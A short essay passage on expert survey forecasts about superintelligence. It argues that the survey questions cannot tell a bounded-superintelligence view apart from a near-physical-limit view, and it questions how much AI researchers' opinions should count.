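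The most popular single forecast for the period to 2040 is close to the low-returns view. For the decades after human-level AI, the median answers point to much larger changes, with an 80% chance of a dramatic acceleration and a 60% chance of machines vastly better than people. Both answers fit the bounded-superintelligence view, but they also fit the near-physical-limit view, because no survey question distinguishes between the two views.

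To separate them, a question would have to name a level of capability, such as outperforming ten thousand experts who work together for ten years, or designing machines within a factor of ten of what physics allows. Even then, it would be hard to know whom to believe, because nobody has yet made a testable prediction about superintelligence. People who choose to work on AI may also expect more of it than outsiders do, and publishing a paper on training neural networks doesn't give someone special knowledge of molecular engineering, politics or the limits of persuasion.
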